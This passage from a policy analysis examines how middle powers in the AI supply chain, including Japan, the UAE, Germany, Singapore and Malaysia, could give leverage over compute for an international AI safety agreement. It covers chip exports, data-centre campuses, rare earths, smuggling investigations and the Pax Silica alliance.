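Noetra, a new company, is building a Japanese AI model for robots and industry. The government has allocated it 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) up to March 2027, and Sony, SoftBank and NEC are among the companies helping, according to *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026). *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) reports that Noetra's data centre will draw about 140 megawatts and hold 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors.

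Noetra aims to reduce Japan's reliance on foreign AI, but it will depend on an American company for its processors. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, calls the project a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*).

The cluster would be large enough to matter for an agreement. Even if each Rubin processor were only as fast as those in the Korean example (2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent use), the cluster would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about ten hours and reach 10²⁶ in about six weeks.

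### Four trajectories to the end of 2029

These likelihoods are rough judgements. Rapidus counts as a second source if it makes AI processors in volume for at least one large outside customer. That could happen alongside any of the other trajectories, so the figures add up to more than 100 percent.

| Trajectory | Likelihood | Motive | Checking | Enforcement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
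| Japan remains a quiet supplier aligned with Washington | 70% | Little change | Slight help | Help, if Washington agrees | Little change |
| Rapidus becomes a second source of leading chips | 15% | Slight harm | Little change | Mixed | Little change |
| Japan and China cut each other off | 10% | Harm | Harm | Harm | Slight harm |
| Tokyo, The Hague and Seoul coordinate their controls | 10% | Mixed | Help | Help, if Washington agrees | Slight help |

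**Quiet alignment** fits both Japan's reliance on American military protection and its companies' wish to keep selling to China. It would also leave inspectors with useful sales records. If a Chinese fab receives 10,000 litres of photoresist a month, uses 2 millilitres per coat and coats each wafer 35 times, it can process at most about 143,000 wafers a month. As with ASML's machine records, inspectors could not use this estimate to tell AI chips from phone chips. But because photoresist spoils, deliveries have to follow current production fairly closely.

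A photoresist halt would also be a stronger penalty than a halt to machine servicing. In the earlier example, a foundry with three months' stock would stop completely once the stock ran out. The country's compute would stop growing after 11 months, at 155 units, whereas without servicing it would reach 177.5 by month 24. The American rule on foreign chipmaking equipment does not list photoresist, so Japan has more legal freedom here than the Netherlands has with ASML's machines, though it would still be unlikely to act against American wishes.

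If Rapidus succeeded, it would slightly weaken Washington's motive for restraint, as TSMC's move to Arizona would. Inspectors would have one more fab to visit, in a country likely to admit them. A buyer that TSMC refused to supply could turn to Rapidus unless Tokyo applied the same penalties. *Rapidus拚明年2奈米量產 搶台積電外溢訂單成頭號挑戰* (魏, 2026) cites an analyst who expects TSMC to keep about 80 percent of the market, which would leave Rapidus competing with Samsung and Intel for the rest.

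**A mutual cut-off** could follow a military incident near Taiwan or a formal Chinese ban on mineral exports. Chinese chip output would fall within months, but Beijing would probably blame Washington as well as Tokyo, making talks on AI much harder. Japan would have used its best penalty before there was an agreement to enforce, and its companies would no longer have sales records to share. The main reason to doubt this path is that Tokyo and Beijing have avoided it through a year of serious hostility.

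Coordinating export controls with the Netherlands and South Korea would close gaps that each country leaves when it acts alone. ASML and Nikon make almost all the immersion lithography machines available outside China, so neither company could fill the other's orders if both governments refused licences. South Korea would add controls on memory chips, and the three countries could compare their records of what Chinese fabs receive. But South Korea may be wary because Japan restricted exports of chip materials to it in 2019, and the MATCH Act would leave the three countries less to decide together by making them all follow American rules. If they kept some freedom, they could promise China steady supplies in return for compliance with an AI agreement. Photoresist would be the easiest item to promise without American consent, but China can already buy it, so Japan would only be promising to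 keep selling it.

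## The UAE: energy, data centres and capital

Electricity, land and investment money are available in plenty of countries, so the UAE has many competitors, whereas Japan's photoresist makers have almost none. The UAE's strength is that it can offer all three together, quickly and on a very large scale.

### Why speed matters more than cheap power

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities. The outlook lists delays in grid connections among the main limits on growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than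 the grids can now support, and some of these projects will never go ahead.

A company can build a data centre in about two years. The IEA estimated in 2025 that building a new transmission line takes four to eight years in an advanced economy.

A 1-gigawatt cluster uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so power that is 3 cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour saves about $260 million a year. If the cluster costs $30 billion and lasts five years, it loses about $500 million of its value each month. By this rough estimate, getting a finished cluster running one month earlier is worth almost twice as much as a year of cheaper power.

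Abu Dhabi can move fast because state-linked companies own the grid, much of the power supply and the main data centre developer. But if the UAE withdrew its offer, an American company could build in Texas, Norway or Saudi Arabia, or generate its own power on site. It would lose perhaps a year or two, so the UAE has much less leverage than a supplier nobody can replace.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

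During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus with a 1-gigawatt first phase, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The project's leader is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The first phase is called Stargate UAE, after the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build data centres.

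In early December 2026, G42's data centre company, Khazna, finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the UAE–US AI campus and began testing them before they go into use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The campus therefore has 4 percent of its planned capacity built and probably none in regular service. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

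The table assumes that each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, and averages 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the Korean example. It also assumes that every chip works on the same model.

| Part of the campus | Power | Chips it could hold | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 megawatts | 100,000 | 12 days |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 500,000 | 2 to 3 days |
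| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | 2.5 million | 11 hours |

Even the first two buildings could therefore train a model above the threshold in South Korea's AI law. The full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### Who may receive the chips

The UAE needs American permission for every advanced Nvidia chip. In return for access, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

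G42 had begun to move away from China earlier. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. It sold its shares in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The break was only partial. Another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, reportedly took over G42's China-focused fund, and Emirati telecoms companies still use Huawei equipment. In 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

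In November 2025 the U.S. government let G42 buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 GB300s would use about a third of the power capacity of the first two buildings.

The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced much of this licensing with a list of approved buyers in July 2026. Under the rule, which appears in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

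- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The rule sets no limit on quantity, but the approved buyers must be the final users, and the ordinary bans on dangerous uses and customers still apply.

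G42 and Core42 will have to apply again unless they "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define this phrase. It might mean registering in the United States, moving their headquarters there or selling control to Americans. Sheikh Tahnoun would presumably find selling control much harder to accept than the other two.

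The terms could also change with American politics. The bureau promised to "favorably review" chip licences involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

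### What MGX's money buys

MGX's founding partners are G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and its first fund raised $49 billion. MGX has invested in three competing American developers (Varghese (2026), *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). It co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, joined a later one of $65 billion, and bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. By 19 November, its Anthropic stake showed a paper gain of about $20 billion. It also co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI and joined a $20 billion round for xAI. The totals for these rounds include other investors' money. In October, OpenAI was in talks with MGX and the asset manager BlackRock about another $30 billion (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*).

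Varghese does not report what voting rights come with any of these stakes. Ordinary votes would not give MGX much control anyway, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of its business, and Anthropic set up a trust to choose most of its directors.

MGX's influence probably comes from the prospect that it will invest more. In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Amodei acknowledged that investors who might join later rounds gain some soft power, and proposed taking Gulf money without giving the investors control. This influence is greatest when a company needs cash and has few other offers. Anthropic is hardly in that position, since investors reportedly ordered nearly seven times the shares offered in its listing.

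MGX's money also helps other places compete with Abu Dhabi. The fund plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the developer Mistral and a French state bank.

### What the war changed

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

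Iran also named 18 technology companies as targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, arguing that they contributed to the war against it. In April its armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of the supposed site. The real site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Emirati authorities have been revising the campus plan since the attacks began, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase will probably continue with added protection, while the other 4 gigawatts will probably be split among several sites across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

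The closure of the Strait of Hormuz threatened the campus's supply of building materials more than its supply of chips. Servers are valuable enough for their weight to be sent by air. G42's 35,000 chips would fit in about 490 racks weighing some 700 tonnes, or roughly seven cargo flights. Transformers, generators and cooling equipment normally travel by sea, although the UAE has ports outside the strait, at Fujairah and Khor Fakkan.

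The UAE's electricity supply does not depend much on the strait, because the country has its own gas and nuclear power and imports additional gas from Qatar by pipeline. Missiles could still hit its power plants. The wider energy market has fared worse. The IEA's *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* argues that how much the market changes permanently depends on how long the shock lasts.

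War insurance could remove the UAE's price advantage. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. If this cover cost 1 percent of a cluster's value each year, a $30 billion cluster would cost $300 million a year to insure, more than the $260 million that cheaper power saved in the earlier example.

The war also brought the UAE closer to Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the country's help in the campaign against Iran as one reason for relaxing its rules, which made chips easier for the UAE to get at a time when data centres there were becoming riskier to build.

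### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, received the same approval for 35,000 chips in November 2025. It plans to buy 600,000 chips and develop data centres with xAI, including one of 500 megawatts, according to Reuters. Saudi Arabia has more land than the UAE and a Red Sea coast far from the Strait of Hormuz, but Humain does not have G42's standing approval.

Qatar also has capital, and its state fund has invested in Anthropic. Its most distinctive product is helium, which chipmakes use to cool wafers during etching because it conducts heat well and is chemically inert. Qatar makes about a third of the world's supply as a by-product of liquefied natural gas. A Qatari embargo on one country would cause only a passing shortage, because producers elsewhere supply the other two thirds. Closing the Strait of Hormuz would be worse, because it would cut off a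 third of the world's supply at once. Stocks cannot cover a long gap, since liquid helium slowly boils away and its containers hold it for only about six weeks. But chipmakers can outbid most other buyers, so they would probably pay more and keep working.

### Five trajectories to the end of 2029

These likelihoods are rough judgements. The figures for the other four trajectories add up to 100 percent, and MGX could ask for safety terms under any of them.

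| Trajectory | Likelihood | Motive | Checking | Enforcement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A host under US licence | 65% | Little change | Mixed | Help, if Washington agrees | Help, with gaps |
| A hedge with Chinese chips and models | 10% | Mixed | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| A haven outside any limits | 5% | Harm | Harm | Harm | Severe harm |
| A site that war has made too risky | 20% | Little change | Mixed | Little change | Slight help |
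| An investor that asks for safety terms | 5% | Slight help | Slight help | Little change | Little change |

Hosting under US licence is the most likely outcome because the UAE has already accepted the terms and American companies have committed to the site. An early sign of this would be the bureau renewing G42's approval in April 2027.

An AI safety agreement that applied only to American and Chinese territory would not cover the campus. Limits on each country's developers wherever they worked would close that gap, and would also bind G42 if it became an American company.

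They would not bind the Emirati government, whose agencies can now buy AI chips without a licence. Washington could require the UAE to join the agreement in return for more chips, and the UAE would find that hard to refuse.

American officials could check the campus fairly easily, but Beijing would want to send its own inspectors, and Washington is unlikely to welcome Chinese officials beside an air base with American troops. Gupta also notes that US law can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad, so China would not see an American-run site as neutral. An Emirati-run building away from the base, with no military customers, would be a better place for joint checks. It would also fit Gupta's proposal to separate civilian and military computing so that civilian sites keep their legal protection.

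*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, lists hedging as one of four strategies, but hedging would put the UAE's supply of Nvidia chips at risk. Huawei reportedly offered Gulf buyers a few thousand processors in 2025 and found little interest in the UAE. Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand at home, so a large offer is unlikely before the late 2020s. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune also argues that a country that builds on American chips and cloud services faces high switching costs for decades. Chinese models are a more realistic hedge than Chinese chips because they are cheap to adopt and can run on American chips.

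Large Chinese clusters in the UAE would weaken an agreement unless Beijing's limits under it also covered them. Washington would have no records of the chips in these clusters, and a buyer that lost American supplies could turn to Huawei. The one benefit is that both powers would have something to lose in the UAE, so they might find it more acceptable as a broker.

The UAE would do the most damage to an agreement by becoming a haven for the training it restricts. In the hostage example, a government without a hostage had to be 75 percent sure that its rival would comply. If training in the UAE made mutual restraint worth half a point less (A − D falls from 1 to 0.5), the government would have to be 86 percent sure. If it made restraint worth a full point less, no amount of confidence would be enough.

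If a developer in a haven published a frontier open model, no government could recall the copies, so the damage would be permanent. G42 has joined an alliance that Nvidia started to promote open AI, and Xiao calls frontier open models "essential" (Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

The UAE is unlikely to openly defy an AI safety agreement, because it relies on the United States for chips and air defence. It would more plausibly become a haven with American consent, if Washington accepted limits at home but left the Gulf out of the agreement to please American companies.

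A second round of attacks, or insurers withdrawing cover, could make the Gulf too risky for new clusters. Developers would build elsewhere, mostly in the United States, so an agreement would have one fewer country to bring in. If developers instead moved only some of their computing to dispersed and underground sites, inspection would be harder. Satellites could no longer see the underground halls, although the sites would still draw power and give off heat. Inspectors would need Emirati grid records and the right to visit. The Gulf would also be a poor place for the United States and China to keep clusters as security for their promises, since a missile could destroy the clusters.

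MGX could ask Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to accept the same safety terms, such as admitting outside evaluators, before it joined another funding round. Common terms would ease each company's fear that its rivals would skip the precautions. But MGX's directors want revenue growth, and other investors could supply the money without conditions. The terms also would not affect Chinese developers. A fund owned by Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, backed the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024, so a Saudi investor might be able to raise safety terms with both American and Chinese developers.

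## Other countries with a hold on the supply chain

The UAE can offer a complete data-centre site, but most other countries in the AI supply chain control a single piece of it. Germany makes parts for ASML's machines, Britain is home to the chip designer Arm, and Germany, Japan and South Korea build heavy power equipment. Australia mines rare earths, although China refines most of the world's supply. Investigators suspect that restricted Nvidia chips reached China through Singapore and Malaysia.

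### German mirrors and British chip designs

The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf are the only suppliers of the mirrors and lasers, respectively, in ASML's EUV machines. Zeiss estimates that chipmakers use its optics to make about 80 percent of the world's chips. Germany's position is as strong as the Netherlands' if judged only by how hard its products are to replace.

Germany would struggle to use that position without Dutch cooperation. For most dual-use goods, EU law lets a government require a licence for a sale to another member state only if several conditions are met, one of which is that the goods will not be processed in that state before they leave the EU. ASML builds the mirrors into machines in the Netherlands, so Germany could not meet that condition. It could invoke public security instead, but it would probably have to defend the decision in court against the Netherlands.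 ASML is also by far the largest buyer of these optics, so halting sales would hurt Zeiss almost as quickly as ASML.

Berlin does control what German companies send directly to customers outside the EU, such as the Zeiss tools that chipmakers use to check and repair masks. It could also stop Chinese toolmakers from buying German machines for polishing and measuring optics. The optics are probably the hardest part of China's EUV project.

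The most plausible shift is that Germany copies Dutch limits on lithography parts and servicing. The MATCH Act would make this more likely, because Washington would want to close any German route around it. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) expects that if the United States forced ASML to stop servicing Chinese factories, Beijing might punish the Netherlands to deter other countries. Berlin would have a reason to hesitate, because the Nexperia ban hurt German carmakers.

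Britain's hold is weaker. Arm licenses designs for general-purpose processors, and Nvidia uses them in the Grace processor sold alongside its AI chips. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, Arm suspended work with the company because some of its designs contained American technology. Arm resumed work months later after concluding that its main designs were of British origin. In 2022 it reportedly declined to offer Alibaba its fastest server designs because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

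A British halt would have little effect on American developers for years, because Nvidia reportedly has a 20-year Arm licence, and it also sells systems that use Intel or AMD processors instead.

### Turbines and transformers

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan build most of the world's large gas turbines. Doosan Enerbility of South Korea is a newer competitor. More companies make large transformers, including Siemens Energy, the Japanese-owned Hitachi Energy, and Hyosung and HD Hyundai Electric of South Korea.

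At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of gas turbines and planned to build about 20 gigawatts a year, so a new customer faced a wait of roughly four years. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid.

These queues give Berlin, Tokyo and Seoul less leverage than it might appear. An export halt would not affect power stations already running, and developers can turn to smaller engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. xAI ran portable gas turbines at its Memphis data centre while it waited for a larger grid connection. A halt would barely affect China, which makes its own transformers and gets only about 3 percent of its electricity from gas. The three governments could therefore slow American developers and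 their hosts, but they have no comparable hold on Chinese developers.

A manufacturer also has limited control over where its machines end up after it sells them. Siemens sold four turbines for a power station in southern Russia, and in 2017 they turned up in Crimea, where EU sanctions prohibited them. Siemens sued in Russia but failed to get them back.

Turbines are at least much easier to find than chips. They weigh hundreds of tonnes, and their makers often monitor them remotely. An inspection agency with access to the makers' order books would learn of some large new sites years before they opened.

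The makers are adding capacity, so waiting times will probably fall towards the end of the decade. Developers could then build faster and in more places, which would slightly weaken the case for restraint and mean that an agreement had to cover more sites.

### Rare earths and refining

China has the strongest hold in this group. *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) reports that China supplies 90 percent of the world's processed rare earths and of the magnets made from them. Electric motors, including many in chipmaking tools, depend on these magnets.

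In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Ford had to stop production at a Chicago plant for a week in May. That month the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in early July as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments.

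In October Beijing went further and claimed authority over foreign goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, a rule much like the American foreign direct product rule. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, Beijing suspended the rule, and Washington suspended its extension of the blacklist to companies half owned by blacklisted firms. Washington had extended the blacklist just before the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia.

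Twice in one year, China got the United States to pull back an export control, something the Dutch never managed with ASML. The controls were poorly targeted, though, and Reiners points out that they also hurt European companies.

China built this position through refining, and it also dominates the refining of other minerals. Akimitsu gives graphite processing a concentration score of 8,649 and cobalt refining a score of 6,241. Gallium occurs in trace amounts in aluminium ore and has no deposits of its own, so other countries that refine the ore could extract it.

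Australia is the obvious place to do so, and it also mines rare earths. These were the companies' targets in 2025, and mining projects often run late:

| Australian project | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, with a refinery in Malaysia | Light rare earths, plus some dysprosium and terbium | Already producing |
| Alcoa and partners, Western Australia | Gallium, about a tenth of world supply | Late 2026 |
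| Iluka, Western Australia | Light and heavy rare earths | 2027 |
| Arafura, Northern Territory | Light rare earths | About 2029 |

Refined metal still has to be made into magnets, and the American company MP Materials plans to open a large new magnet plant in 2028. Japan's experience suggests that reducing reliance on China will be slow. After China held back rare earths during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in Lynas and other sources, but took more than a decade to cut its reliance on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

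Refining gives some middle powers a hold on China as well. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, writes that Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of China's silicon, although China is the largest producer of raw silicon. The 69 percent figure is presumably for the very pure silicon that chips need, since China makes nearly all the world's solar-grade silicon itself.

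If rare earth refineries outside China took over much of the market, the United States would have less to fear from China. That might not help an AI safety agreement, because each side needs some way to punish the other for cheating. The United States can withhold chips, and China's best equivalent is withholding rare earths. An agreement would be more lopsided if China lost that leverage.

### The Megaspeed case

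Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including to Chinese customers. Investigators want to know whether some of its chips also went to China.

In February 2025, Singapore began investigating servers sent through the country to Malaysia. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), companies bought the servers and sent them through Singapore without selling them there. Police suspect that somebody then sent them on from Malaysia, contrary to the declarations.

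The US Commerce Department had opened its own inquiry in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

| Allegation | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China | The United States and Singapore are investigating, and no court has ruled on it |
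| Its former chief executive, Alice Huang, committed offences in Singapore | Police found insufficient evidence, but warned her for giving inaccurate information and barred her from returning |
| She worked for the Chinese government | Unproven; Singapore did not investigate her for espionage |
| Five people took part in fraud over Nvidia servers | Singapore has charged them, in a case that does not include charges against Megaspeed |

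Megaspeed calls its business "legitimate and lawful" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate (Associated Press, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026). It did not answer the specific allegations. In the fraud case, the charges against the fifth defendant concern 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). Another defendant has pleaded not guilty, Hess reported in July (*Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, 2026).

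In November, newspapers reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang. He resigned on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, temporarily took over. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports (ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026)). His resignation is not evidence that Nvidia knew of any smuggling, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly questioned whether the company took export controls seriously.

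### Washington's new rule

Four days later, the Commerce Department released a rule on both renting and reselling chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two main controls:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.
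- Advanced chips need a licence to enter Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American and the exporter reports the sale.

Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to sign Pax Silica at the start, and Ang quotes an economist who called the country a "trusted node" for AI supply chains.

The threshold for "a lot" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about five and a half weeks to perform the draft treaty's 10²⁴. Data centres that share work over a network count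 as one site, so a customer cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading a training run across several buildings.

The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences that include import restrictions and a lower status in its licensing system.

### Why transit records matter

These likelihoods are rough judgements for the period to the end of 2029, and the shifts are independent of each other.

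| Shift | Likelihood | Motive | Checking | Enforcement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin copies Dutch limits on lithography parts and servicing | 35% | Little change | Slight harm | Mixed | Little change |
| Waits for turbines and transformers fall below two years | 40% | Slight harm | Little change | Little change | Slight harm |
| Refiners outside China meet half of other countries' demand for heavy rare earths | 20% | Mixed | Little change | Mixed | Little change |
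| Singapore and Malaysia keep full records of AI chips and data-centre customers | 50% | Slight help | Help | Help | Help |

The last shift would help most, because only the data centre's operator knows when a Chinese developer is renting chips in Malaysia. Chip factories' records and satellite images cannot show this.

Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their users. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Much of that half is probably used for ordinary computing. But if a tenth of it powered AI chips at 2 kilowatts each, that would be 35,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month at the speed assumed for Abu Dhabi.

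Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips abroad, but it does not license their import, so officials have no full list of what came in and cannot easily tell what is missing. The trade ministry is now checking with customs whether companies re-exported any of the chips. Recording serial numbers at the border would be simpler than most of the chip-tracking schemes described earlier and would need no new technology.

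Records in transit states are not enough by themselves. Singapore's police needed information from Super Micro, the American server maker in the replica-server case, and asked US authorities for help several times from July 2025, but say they have received little. Suppliers' sales records and the destination's customs records would have to go to the same place as the transit records.

Singapore also does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors rely on fraud charges. An agreement that included both the United States and China would not be unilateral, and Singapore could write the agreement's limits into its own law. Its customs service might then do much more than it now does to help the United States.

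Malaysia also has a commercial reason to keep records of who rents its data centres. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres were on hold until Washington's position became clear, and credible records would reassure lenders. Chinese customers might leave if Malaysia gave their names to the United States, but they would have less reason to do so if the records went to an agency that Beijing had also accepted. Until such an agency exists, Malaysia could collect and hold the records itself, so that inspectors would not have to reconstruct years of rentals after a treaty came into force.

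## Alliances around the AI supply chain

Singapore and Malaysia, like the countries that make the chips, memory and machines, have to decide whom to share their chip records with. Since July 2026 they have been able to choose between two groups of states, one led by the United States and one by China. The group a country joins affects the value of its position in the supply chain.

### Four strategies

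In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, Chatham House describes four strategies for countries that cannot match the two leaders:

- Specialise: become indispensable in one or two parts of the supply chain, and stop foreigners from buying the companies that matter. Chatham House's cautionary example is Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014.
- Align: commit to one large power in return for access, preferably with written terms and a way out.
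- Pool (Chatham House says "share"): buy computing power, write rules and bargain jointly with other countries.
- Hedge: combine AI from several foreign suppliers and keep the ability to switch between them.

| Holder | Chatham House's placing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Specialise | Specialised, and follows US export controls under protest |
| Taiwan | Specialise | Specialised, and follows most US policy on China |
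| South Korea | None | Specialised in memory, aligned on defence, and building its own models |
| Japan | Hedge | Specialised in materials, aligned on export controls, hedging over which AI it uses |
| UAE | Align | Aligned, by agreement with Washington |
| EU | Pool | Pools rules and research money, but members compete over data centres |

Specialising is about what a country makes, while the other three strategies are about whom it works with. A country can therefore follow two strategies at once, and most of these countries do.

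The strategic value of ASML's machines to the Netherlands depends on which countries it allies with. If the Dutch withhold the machines on their own, they have no partners to share any retaliation. In a US-led group, a Dutch refusal to sell closes a gap in American export controls, but Washington largely decides when the Dutch refuse. In a Chinese-led group, the Netherlands would soon have no new EUV machines to offer, because ASML would lose its light sources from San Diego. An alliance with other suppliers would let them share the harm from retaliation, but it would hardly add to the Dutch ability to stop chip production, since a fab already needs every input.

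### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), the first signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Ten more joined at a summit in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU (the full list is in Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). France had at first opposed the EU joining.

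Counts of Pax Silica's signatories differ. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counted 24 in September, including the EU, while ITIF counted 25 in August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, though Taiwan has only endorsed the principles.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to rather little. They "encourage" joint projects ranging from mineral refining to frontier models, recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology, and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The text contains no deadlines, penalties or list of controlled goods.

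Membership does not guarantee access to chips either. Singapore was a founding signatory, yet since November most buyers there have needed an American licence for advanced chips. The MATCH Act mainly targets the Netherlands and Japan, which are both members.

On 15 November 2026, ten members went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying the technologies and infrastructure that need protection. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that the signatories have no common control list and no binding joint export controls. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, although some EU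 governments worried that such broad rules would limit Europe's freedom to regulate.

The money is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. In August it invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would verify cargo with cryptographic records, starting in Panama. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed total funding of zero. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. A working system could supply some of the transit records that Malaysia lacks, but China would have little reason to trust them if the United States ran it.

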